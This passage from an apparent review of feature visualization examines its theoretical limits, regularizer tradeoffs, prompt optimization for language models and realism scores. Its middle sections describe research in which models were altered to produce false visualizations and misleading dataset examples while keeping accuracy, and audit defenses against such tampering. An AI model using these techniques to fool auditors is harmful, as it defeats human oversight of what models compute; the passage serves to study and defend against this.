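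More importantly, the decoder's only evidence is the extremes. An auditor who can make a synthetic picture has the network and can also run it on other inputs. If the auditor uses the picture to predict the responses to 100 new photographs and gets 95 right, the picture has been useful for photographs of that kind. The theorems rule out a guarantee from the picture alone, so they don't conflict with such a result, or with the experiments, covered in a later section, in which people predict responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer currently has no way of knowing in advance whether such predictions will work for a given unit.

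The theory suggests that units whose response is closer to a straight line should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on 84 units of the image classifier Inception-V1. Earlier experiments had measured how well people could use the pictures for these units. Starting from photographs that activated a unit strongly, they ran the search and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for an affine unit. At the start of the search, smaller angles went with better human scores (the rank correlation was −0.36), but the correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps. They also measured how far the search strayed from a straight path, which had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The evidence is weak because the result depends on the measure and the number of steps.

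### Whether more pictures or a regularizer would help

Several different pictures of a unit give an auditor more evidence, and in the fur example from the first section they corrected a mistaken interpretation. But ten pictures show the function's value at only ten points, all where it is high. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them, and that the same limitation applies to the dataset images that activate a unit most.

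An intermediate measurement can be more useful than another maximum. If we know that a function increases to a maximum of 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and we measure 0.7 at x = 0.8, its value at x = 0.9 must be between 0.7 and 1, which rules out x⁵⁰. An auditor can get such measurements by running the network on images that only partly resemble the picture, such as a wolf or a toy dog.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a regularizer does change the result for affine units. If we subtract a penalty equal to the squared distance from medium gray (0.5, 0.5) from each of the earlier two-pixel functions, each pixel of the best input equals 0.5 plus half its weight. The best input is then (0.95, 0.55) for one function and (0.55, 0.95) for the other. An auditor who knows the penalty can calculate the weights exactly from these pictures, because an affine function has the same slope everywhere.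 The slope of a deep network can vary, so the auditor can learn at most the slope at one point from the regularized picture.

The picture also sets an upper limit on the response to every other input. If x* is the true maximum of f(x) − λR(x), then for every x

f(x) ≤ f(x*) + λ(R(x) − R(x*))

Suppose the picture x* has an activation of 20 and a penalty of 5, and a photograph has a penalty of 2. The photograph's activation can then be at most 17. This limit doesn't help distinguish between photographs if their activations are normally between 0 and 6. There is no lower limit, because x* would still be the maximum if the unit responded less to any other input. A real search may also stop at a local maximum, and then even the upper limit can fail.

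### Altered models

An accuracy test measures a network's behavior on real data but does not constrain its response to other inputs. For example, if all photographs lie between 0 and 0.6 on a line, two units can respond identically in that interval even though one peaks at 0.7 and the other at 1. Every test on photographs would give the same results for both units, but activation maximization would produce a different synthetic picture for each.

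Researchers have deliberately exploited this freedom. Geirhos and colleagues, and Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, altered models to produce false synthetic pictures while still handling photographs almost as before. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, altered models to yield misleading dataset examples while keeping accuracy nearly the same.

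Unlike false synthetic pictures, misleading dataset examples really are the photographs that activate the altered unit most, so the unit's response to at least some photographs must have changed. They mislead an auditor who assumes they represent everything else the unit responds to. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both kinds of explanation in the same model and measured how well the units' rankings of images were preserved. In one layer of AlexNet the average rank correlation was 0.75, which means that about 87% of image pairs kept their order. In another layer it was −0.28, so the units' function had probably changed. In the layer with the high correlation, a sample of images from the whole range of activations would probably have shown more of what the units still did.

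The tests covered only some regularizers. Geirhos and colleagues used the 2017 recipe, with Fourier parametrization and random transformations. The false pictures also appeared when they started the search from a photograph instead of noise. Bareeva and colleagues tested plain pixel search, Fourier parametrization with and without transformations and, on one vision transformer, MACO. They caution that they did not try every technique. Neither group lists total variation, a generative prior or VITAL among the methods it tested.

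A generative prior might offer some protection by keeping the search closer to photographs, on which an altered model has to behave normally to stay accurate. But the pictures still aren't photographs, and the misleading dataset examples suggest that staying among real images isn't enough. Geirhos and colleagues also obtained false pictures from a network trained to resist adversarial examples, so making the network more stable wasn't enough either.

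They conclude that feature visualizations are unreliable for an auditor who did not train the model, and recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. The evidence supports this for harmless-looking pictures, which don't show that a unit is harmless. A suspicious picture can still be useful, because the auditor can test the suspected fault on real photographs.

### Defenses and what they miss

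The simplest defense is to compare synthetic pictures with dataset examples, which Bareeva and colleagues tested on two altered units. Of the 100 test photographs that activated each unit most, about 91 were the same before and after the alteration for one unit and about 72 for the other (reported as overlaps of 0.84 and 0.56, the shared images as a fraction of all images on either list). The subject of the false picture appeared in none of the 100 photographs for one unit and in only one for the other. That photograph ranked first, however, so an auditor who looked only at the top example would have seen the false picture confirmed.

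This comparison can't detect a model in which both kinds of explanation mislead in the same way. It also needs suitable test data. Bareeva and colleagues used labeled images, and expect the method to work less well on inputs unlike the training data. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because unaltered networks produce mismatches too, as in the example of the eye and the whole dog.

Predicting responses to fresh inputs tests the explanation more directly. The auditor writes down which new photographs should activate the unit, including some that resemble the picture only partly, and then runs the network. This test is more reliable if the developer doesn't know the photographs in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows all the queries before it has to answer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits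 against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves that a provider that can't tell which inputs belong to the audit can pass with high probability only by behaving better on a nontrivial fraction of all the candidate inputs. Both papers are about testing whether a model's decisions are fair, but the same reasoning applies here. An auditor can keep the queries hidden by running the model on their own computers, but a developer could still guess that they will come from ImageNet, so it is safer to collect photographs elsewhere.

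Fresh inputs are good at revealing common faults and poor at revealing rare ones. If a unit behaves unexpectedly on 1% of photographs, the chance that 300 random photographs miss all of these cases is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If it does so on one photograph in 10,000, the chance of missing such photographs is 97%. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't always help. It studies fairness audits in which a platform may change its model afterwards, as long as the model still gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. If the platform's type of model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling, because the answer to one query reveals nothing about the others. Geirhos and colleagues' theorems rest on the same fact, that a few known values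 don't restrict a sufficiently flexible function elsewhere. Someone with the weights can at least look for rare triggers in other ways, such as editing photographs or searching for inputs on which the unit behaves unexpectedly.

The auditor should also avoid relying on one fixed procedure. Geirhos and colleagues considered a scenario that favors the developer, in which the visualization technique stays the same and only the model changes. They expect a game of cat and mouse, because an auditor can probably find a technique that gets around any particular alteration, and a developer can then adapt to that technique. In Nanfack and colleagues' work, for example, tracing which earlier units contributed to a unit's response offered some protection against their original alteration, but not against a later one designed to defeat this check. If the developer has to hand over the weights before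 the auditor chooses the starting images, regularizers and number of steps, the developer can't tailor the model to those choices.

Switching procedures won't expose an alteration that affects many of them. Bareeva and colleagues altered a vision transformer to falsify ordinary Fourier-based pictures, and MACO's pictures of the same unit were false too. The researchers left the architecture unchanged, so inspecting it for unexpected parts would not have revealed the alteration. Different settings also produce different pictures of unaltered networks, so when two procedures disagree about a unit, the auditor still has to check the unit's responses to real images to see which picture is more accurate.

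## How much activation natural-looking inputs give up

Even in a network nobody has tampered with, a regularizer moves the search away from the inputs that activate a unit most. An ablation, which removes the parts of a regularizer one at a time, shows how much each part lowers the activation. There is an ablation for MACO, which fixes the amplitude of every wave in the image and searches over the phases.

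### MACO's ablation

Fel and colleagues maximized class logits in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. For each version of the method, they reported the logit and two measures of realism. The plausibility score compares each picture with photographs of its class, and the FID compares the whole set with photographs. For both, lower values mean closer resemblance.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
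|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The removals are cumulative, so the fourth version has only the fixed amplitudes left. Removing the mask hardly changes the logit or the FID, but it worsens the plausibility score by 46.2, more than removing the noise does. Fel and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the mask has no significant effect. Removing the crops raises the logit by 3.1 and the FID by 91.1, and then removing the noise raises them by another 3.5 and 25.3. (The paper prints both FID changes with a minus sign, but the scores rise.) The 3.5 is the effect of removing noise from a search that already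 lacks crops, so removing the noise first might have divided the gain differently.

Complete MACO reaches 44% of the logit that MACO reaches with fixed amplitudes alone. The Fourier method with its usual transformations reaches 26% of the logit it reaches without them.

Fixing the amplitudes seems to reduce activation only slightly. With no other constraints on the search, MACO reaches 11.7 and the Fourier method 12.4, a difference of about 6%. But fixing the amplitudes alone also does little for realism, since MACO's FID is then slightly worse than the Fourier method's (324.5 against 312.5). Most of the gain in realism and most of the loss in activation come from the crops and the noise.

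Fel and colleagues describe an "inherent tradeoff" between the logit and the realism scores. The figures support this within each method but not between the two complete methods, because MACO has the higher logit and the better scores on both realism measures. A method can give up a lot of activation and gain little realism.

### What the extra logit may consist of

An image with a logit of 11.7 passes the activation test from the first section more easily than one with 5.12, but it doesn't necessarily explain the network better. The logits differ partly because the two searches have different goals. With crops and noise, the search maximizes the average logit over noisy, enlarged pieces of the image, so the evidence for the class has to remain after cropping and small disturbances. Fel and colleagues note that without such transformations, a small change to the image can make the logit drop.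 A response that fragile may rarely occur with photographs. The ablation also has no row for photographs, so we can't tell whether 5.12 is low or high compared with the logits for real photographs of the class.

An example shows how a search can gain many points from something that hardly matters in practice. Suppose a "dog" logit is the sum of one visible feature with a weight of 1 and 10,000 fine details with weights of 0.02. Across photographs, the visible feature has a standard deviation of 3 and each detail has one of 0.05, and all of them vary independently. The visible feature then contributes 9 to the variance of the logit. The details together contribute

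10,000 × (0.02 × 0.05)² = 0.01

or about 0.1% of the total. But a search can raise all the details at once. If it moves each of them by a single standard deviation, the logit rises by

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10

The resulting image would look like noise, and those 10 points would tell us almost nothing about how the network classifies photographs.

If every detail were instead 0.02 higher on average in photographs of dogs than in other photographs, nobody would see the difference, but it would add 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 points to the logit of a typical dog photograph. The unconstrained search would find the same noise as before, but the noise would now show a cue that the network uses all the time, and a regularizer that removed it would hide part of the computation. An auditor couldn't distinguish the two cases from the logit alone and would have to check whether photographs of dogs contain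 more of the pattern than other photographs do.

### Whether the noise means anything

Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth. *Feature Visualization* describes high-frequency patterns as a kind of "cheating", a way of activating neurons that doesn't occur in real life, and attributes them partly to strides and pooling. The noise in Muzellec and colleagues' untrained network supports this view.

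The best evidence on the other side comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an adversary can destroy or reverse this correlation with a small change to the image. To test whether useful, non-robust features exist, they slightly changed each photograph in a training set until an ordinary classifier assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these relabeled photographs and tested it on unaltered ones.

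Although the new network was trained on labels that looked random to a person, it correctly classified 63.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On nine broad categories from ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

Traces of visible features may have helped a little in this version. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues gave each class a fixed wrong target, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible dog would call real dogs "cat". The network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet categories, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and these must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs.

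Ilyas and colleagues apply this to feature visualization, arguing that methods that impose a prior on explanations "actually hide features" that are predictive for ordinary networks. They also acknowledge that some adversarial perturbations don't contain such features, citing an experiment by Nakkiran in which networks could not learn a good classifier from perturbations designed not to transfer between networks.

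*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes how real these features are, using images closer to unregularized visualizations. Li and colleagues started from random noise and changed each image until a classifier's late-layer activations resembled those for a photograph. The results looked like noise. On a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary supervised training on these images gave 64.5% of the accuracy that natural images gave. For two methods that learn without labels, the figures were 14.1% (a diffusion model) and 7.4% (contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same image). When they built the images from an adversarially trained classifier instead, those figures rose to 86.1% and 77.5%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

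This matters more for determining what a photograph contains than for auditing a classifier. A shortcut that helps only supervised classifiers is still part of what they compute, and it resembles a spurious feature, which is the kind of fault an auditor wants to find.

The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns closely tied to visible ones, while others respond to artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did well above chance for most of the images.

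*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a more recent explanation that doesn't fit neatly on either side. It is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The directions for these features can't all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. This does little harm as long as few features are active together. But if 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05, and an image activates each of them at 0.4, their combined effect on "dog" is 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2. Such an image would look like noise because it activates many unrelated features weakly.

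Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons, where they could control the amount of superposition. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. In ResNet18, they used sparse autoencoders to count active features. In the last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average and strongly attacked images activated 351, although a weaker, one-step attack barely changed the number. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to interference between features.

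If they are right, the noise does reflect the network's weights, but it need not correspond to any cue in photographs. An auditor could learn from it how someone might attack the network, but not what the network normally looks for. The experiment with relabeled dogs shows that interference can't explain all of the noise unless the interfering features are themselves useful, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain that result. None of these experiments measures how much of the noise in a given visualization comes from each source, so "artifact" is too strong a word for whatever a regularizer removes.

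### Adversarially robust networks

Another option is to change the network so that the search needs no regularizer. Each step of adversarial training searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 this way on the nine ImageNet categories. They allowed changes with a norm of up to 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image with three color channels, a change of that size is about 0.008 per value, or about 2 of the usual 256 levels.

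Engstrom and colleagues then maximized single units in the layer before the output, using plain gradient ascent. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. In the robust network, each unit produced a recognizable pattern, which was largely the same whether the search started from noise or from various photographs. They named one unit "insect legs" and another "long fish". The test photographs that most activated each unit also contained that unit's pattern.

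A calculation based on a simplified model from Ilyas and colleagues shows what adversarial training changes. Take two classes and two features. The visible feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The faint feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.001. The best ordinary classifier divides each average by the variance to get its weights:

1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.001 = 100

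It relies almost entirely on the faint feature and is right 99.95% of the time. An unregularized picture would show that feature and be correct to do so. In the model, adversarial training has the effect of replacing each variance v with

v/2 + s + √(sv + v²/4)

where s grows with the size of the attacks. For s = 1 the two variances become about 2.62 and 1.03, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.097. The picture now shows mostly the visible feature, and this is again correct, because the new classifier relies on it. But the new classifier is right only about 85% of the time.

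The actual loss of accuracy was smaller. Engstrom and colleagues' robust network classified 92.39% of test images correctly, compared with 98.01% for the ordinary one. Under attack, the robust network's accuracy was 81.91% and the ordinary one's was 4.74%.

For anyone who will use the robust network, this removes much of the tradeoff. The search uses no regularizer, so it loses no activation to one, and nothing in the picture can have come from one. Engstrom and colleagues describe this as moving the human prior into training, where it affects what the network computes and not just how the picture looks. But the picture still shows only an input that maximizes activation, and Geirhos and colleagues obtained false pictures from a robust network too.

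Robust training doesn't help an auditor who has to inspect an ordinary network, because pictures made from a robust copy would explain the copy, not the network being audited. In the two-feature example, the pictures would show the visible feature, while the audited network relies on the faint one.

Newer evidence also suggests that robust networks differ internally. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained against attacks of different strengths. They found that sparse autoencoders limited to the same number of active features reproduced the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign that these networks have less superposition, which would also explain why their units are easier to interpret. This evidence is indirect because there is no way to measure superposition directly in a real network.

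### Prompts instead of pictures

In language models we can follow the loss of activation more closely, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The search looks for a prompt t that maximizes

f(t) − λ × (average of −log p over the tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. The average is the cross-entropy, and its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. This fluency penalty is the −log p(x) from the first section, so it belongs with the generative priors and not with the frequency penalties.

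Gradient ascent can't nudge a word slightly towards another word. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore swap whole tokens:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For every position in a prompt, use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the objective, and shortlist the best 512.
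3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, with one random swap from the shortlist in each copy.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one to help the search escape local maxima.

The result is a series of prompts from fluent to garbled, with the activation of each. Thompson and colleagues did this once for each of six neurons in Pythia-12B, which also supplied the probabilities. The highest activations they found were:

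| Neuron's layer | Perplexity below 100 | Perplexity below 1,000 | No limit | Share kept below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 4.71 | 6.71 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 | 6% |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.00 | 6.78 | 73% |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 | 84% |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.18 | 5.41 | 48% |
| 27 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 | 66% |

For comparison, ordinary 12-token passages typically have a perplexity of about 40, and a passage two standard deviations above the mean has one of about 365. Making the input fluent thus gives up between a sixth of the activation and nearly all of it. Some of this variation is due to chance. In 60 runs on another neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can make the loss look larger or smaller than it is.

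That neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example. A fluent prompt ending in "so for example" reached 7.34, while a garbled one with the same ending reached 10.13, so the extra activation came from the gibberish before that phrase. Other prompts were informative because they were odd. The neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie example", which suggests that it detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. A strong fluency penalty would tend to suppress such prompts.

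### Comparisons with dataset examples

Top dataset examples provide the baseline that MACO's ablation lacks. Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million tokens of text for the passages that most activated the "example" neuron. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is normal for such short passages, their optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the dataset examples did. For random directions in activation space, however, optimized prompts produced higher activations when cross-entropy was not limited, but below a cross-entropy of 6 the best dataset passages produced slightly higher ones.

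In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 sparse autoencoder features in two language models. Thompson and colleagues' method activated 95.1% of the features more strongly than the top dataset example did. Prompts that GPT-4o wrote from a description of the feature and its top examples did so for only 17.3%. Graham and colleagues also tried a variant of the method that periodically keeps the tokens contributing most to the activation, plus a few random ones, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. It activated 60% of features more strongly than the original method and 37% less strongly. More fluent rewriting can therefore raise activation by moving the search out of a local maximum that single-token swaps can't escape.

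The comparison counts any prompt with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 as fluent enough. The upper limit is generous, corresponding to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the 95.1% doesn't mean that natural text won that often. On a sample of prompts, cross-entropy agreed closely with people's fluency ratings (a correlation of 0.94). But Graham and colleagues warn that generic sentences and repeated words improve the score, and that the score depends on which language model computes it.

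Some of their prompts corrected the impression given by the dataset examples. For one feature, the top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the search found prompts about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, question whether a fluency penalty is useful. They ran a token-swapping search on 50 sparse autoencoder features, most of them difficult, with penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set. Three raters then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the scores. Among prompts found without a penalty, those with higher activations were clearer (a correlation of 0.645), and nearly all those that activated the feature more strongly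 than the top dataset example were easy to interpret.

Results from images would suggest the opposite, because maximizing the activation without constraints there produces static. One possible reason for the difference is that sparse autoencoder features are meant to represent single concepts, so a search that reaches a very high activation has probably found the concept. Another is that a garbled prompt can still contain a readable word. Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, starts by building prompts from tokens that the language model considers likely, and applies its fluency penalty mainly towards the end. It activated 70.4% of 486 features more strongly than the plain search did, and its prompts were significantly easier to interpret, so a weak search was a bigger obstacle for these features than a lack of fluency.

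However, the ratings have a bias that matters for audits. Before scoring the prompts, the raters saw each feature's top dataset examples and an explanation written by the researchers. A prompt that revealed something true about the feature but absent from the examples could not get the highest score.

The result is less favorable to fluency when prompts are compared by their effects on the model's output. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searches for a prompt that makes a language model respond as it does to a given original prompt. Adding a fluency penalty produced fewer strange tokens, but the model's responses matched the original ones less closely. Restricting the search to common English tokens did not improve the match either.

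## Whether networks process synthetic pictures as they process photographs

A synthetic picture can activate a unit through a pattern of earlier activations that no photograph produces. A photograph of a dog may activate the "dog" output through earlier units for fur, ears and snouts, while a picture made for that output may rely on the many weak signals described in the previous section. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by the size of the output's activation, so they have looked at the layers between the input and the output.

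### Following the pictures through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues chose 10 ImageNet classes at random and used the 2017 recipe to make 10 pictures for each of these class outputs in Inception-V1. They ran the pictures through the network, along with photographs that it classified correctly. In every layer, they ranked an image's activations from lowest to highest and correlated this ranking with that of another image. (They used only a sample of the possible pairs, since a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years.) Written as a formula, the score from the first section is

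(s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_picture is the average correlation between a picture and photographs of its class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the average between photographs of different classes.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a synthetic "cat" picture resembled those for photographs of cats only about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza do. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The score rose only in the last third. Some rise was expected there because the search increases the class output, which depends on the layers just before it.

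Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether any unfamiliar image would score this low. They repeated the comparisons between photographs with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were still much more similar to each other than a synthetic picture was to photographs of its class. This kind of unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the gap, though the synthetic pictures may differ from ordinary photographs much more than NINCO's photographs do.

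The altered models described earlier provide more evidence that synthetic pictures are a separate kind of input from photographs. One model contained a small classifier that detected synthetic pictures and switched a unit to a different computation. The classifier distinguished them from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, although the test pictures came from units absent from its training data and included unfinished ones from the middle of a search. It was equally accurate on pictures made without random transformations.

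Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the layer scores that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than their evidence. They tested one visualization method on the outputs of one network, chosen because it is known what a class output should respond to. They did not test it on units inside a network, which are what researchers mostly use these pictures to study and whose correct interpretation isn't known in advance.

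The score can also make a small difference look large. Early layers mostly detect edges and colors, which many classes share, so s_same and s_different may be close. If they were 0.12 and 0.10, a drop of 0.02 in a picture's correlation would take its score from 1 to 0. The researchers excluded only layers where the gap was below 0.01. They accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level features, and they rely more on the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects.

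Layout may also account for some of the gap. The largest layer has 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, and the correlation compares all 802,816 activations position by position, so a dog on the left of one picture correlates weakly with the same dog on the right of another. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but they often show one object near the center, whereas synthetic pictures tend to repeat fragments across the whole image. Averaging each channel over all positions before correlating would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

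A more basic difficulty is that the check penalizes pictures that isolate a cause. If a unit responds only to an eye, as in the earlier example, a picture of an eye on a plain background would be an excellent explanation. But it would score low because it would activate few of the units for fur, legs and grass that a photograph of a dog activates. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check and still mislead the viewer. The check is therefore better at detecting possible problems with a picture than at confirming that it is right.

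### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method designed to keep the processing natural. The search starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever activates the unit:

maximize f(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations in an early layer, and τ applies the same random crop and noise to both images. The search uses Fourier parametrization and averages over 16 random versions at every step.

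The penalty applies to an early layer because a penalty on pixels lets faint patterns spread over the background. An image with stripes in two slightly different shades of gray is closer in pixel values to a plain image of either shade than the two plain images are to each other. The striped image is far from both plain images when they are compared in a layer of edge detectors.

To test how networks process accentuated images, the researchers accentuated all 1,751 correctly classified validation photographs from 50 random classes, each towards its own class, at five values of λ from 0 to 10. They then measured the Pearson correlation between each result and the other photographs of its class. With moderate values of λ, the accentuated images correlated with the photographs more closely than the photographs did with one another. The paper plots these correlations by layer and gives no overall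 figure. With λ = 0, the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations, so starting from a photograph was not enough to keep them natural. The strongest penalties kept the early layers very close to natural but made the later ones less so.

The paper calls these images "super-natural", but a correlation above that of photographs doesn't mean a better explanation. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern common to its class, with variance 1, and an unrelated pattern of its own, with variance 3. Two photographs then correlate at 1/4 = 0.25. If a search doubles the common pattern in one of them and leaves the rest alone, its correlation with the others becomes

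2/√((4 + 3)(1 + 3)) ≈ 0.38

A synthetic picture can therefore score higher than real photographs just by exaggerating what a class has in common, so the similarity between photographs is not strictly the upper limit that Geirhos and colleagues treat it as.

Part of the result also follows from the method. The penalty favors images whose activations in an early layer stay close to a photograph's, and an unchanged photograph would score as well as photographs do on average. The later layers are more informative because the penalty does not act on them directly.

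The measure does not capture whether an image contains information about the network, as an experiment with damaged networks shows. Starting from a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the researchers accentuated it towards four bird classes while replacing progressively more of the network's layers with random weights. With the intact network, the photograph changed towards each target. With some random layers, it changed towards seemingly arbitrary things, as it should if the changes depend on what the network has learned. With more random layers, the penalty kept the photograph from changing. A viewer would then have seen an ordinary junco, a natural image that contains no information about the network. So the claim in *Feature Accentuation* that its explanations are "exclusively attributable to the scrutinized model" can apply only to the changes, and a viewer needs the original photograph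 alongside to see them.

Even the changes made to a photograph can mislead. When the researchers accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the outputs it suppressed most, the image changed substantially. A viewer might wrongly think that the network had found something like a bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore fade out regions that did not contribute to the activation in the original photograph. They also acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require changing the photograph more than the penalty allows.

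### Realism and transfer scores

Most papers on new methods don't follow pictures through the layers. They report how realistic the pictures are, usually with the FID (Fréchet inception distance). It passes two sets of images through a network, records the features in a late layer, and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, synthetic pictures with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 score 2.25. The FID therefore rises when pictures lack variety as well as when their content is strange.

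Fel and colleagues evaluated MACO, which fixes the amplitudes of an image's waves, using the FID, the plausibility score from the previous section and a transfer test. The plausibility score measures how far a picture's activations in intermediate layers lie from those of the nearest photographs of its class. For the transfer test, they gave the pictures to six other classifiers and counted how often the classifiers assigned them to the intended class. They made 500 pictures per network, each for a different class output. The table compares MACO with the Fourier method, with transfer rates averaged over the six classifiers.

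| Score (MACO / Fourier method) | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is closer) | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| FID (lower is closer) | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Average transfer | 81% / 40% | 64% / 40% | 91% / 38% |

MACO did better on every score, though its advantage in FID was only 2% to 8%. The plausibility scores are much higher than those in the ablation, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Of the three scores, plausibility is most similar to the layer-by-layer check, since it also compares activations inside a network. But it has no baseline, such as the distance for photographs of other classes, so we can't tell whether 1,473 is less than the distance for an unrelated photograph.

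Transfer between networks can mislead an audit because pictures transfer well if they show what many classifiers have in common. If one network relies on a watermark that the others ignore, a picture of the watermark would transfer badly, although it shows the fault the auditor wants to find. Low transfer may therefore reflect either noise that affects only one network or a real peculiarity of that network.

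Görgün and colleagues used a partly different set of scores for VITAL, which matches a picture's activations to those of reference photographs. They measured how often the network under study assigned a picture to the intended class, and how often CLIP, the model that compares images with text, did so. For the CLIP test, they wrote 80 descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a tiger", averaged CLIP's representations of them, and looked for the class whose average was most similar to the picture. They also tested DeepInversion, which raises a class output while matching statistics of the network's features to those of real images. The results for ResNet50 were:

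| Images | Accuracy of ResNet50 | FID | CLIP's first choice | Among CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% | 92.2% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% | 92.6% |

The low accuracy for MACO is surprising, because its search maximizes the logit of the class that the network should then predict. But maximizing one logit doesn't keep the others low, as explained in the first section. One picture for "Maltese dog" got a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". The low accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, whose MACO pictures for ResNetV2 transferred to other classifiers 82% to 97% of the time. The two groups used different networks, software and image sizes, and size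 clearly matters. When Görgün and colleagues made larger MACO pictures, which looked clearer to them, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 2.1%.

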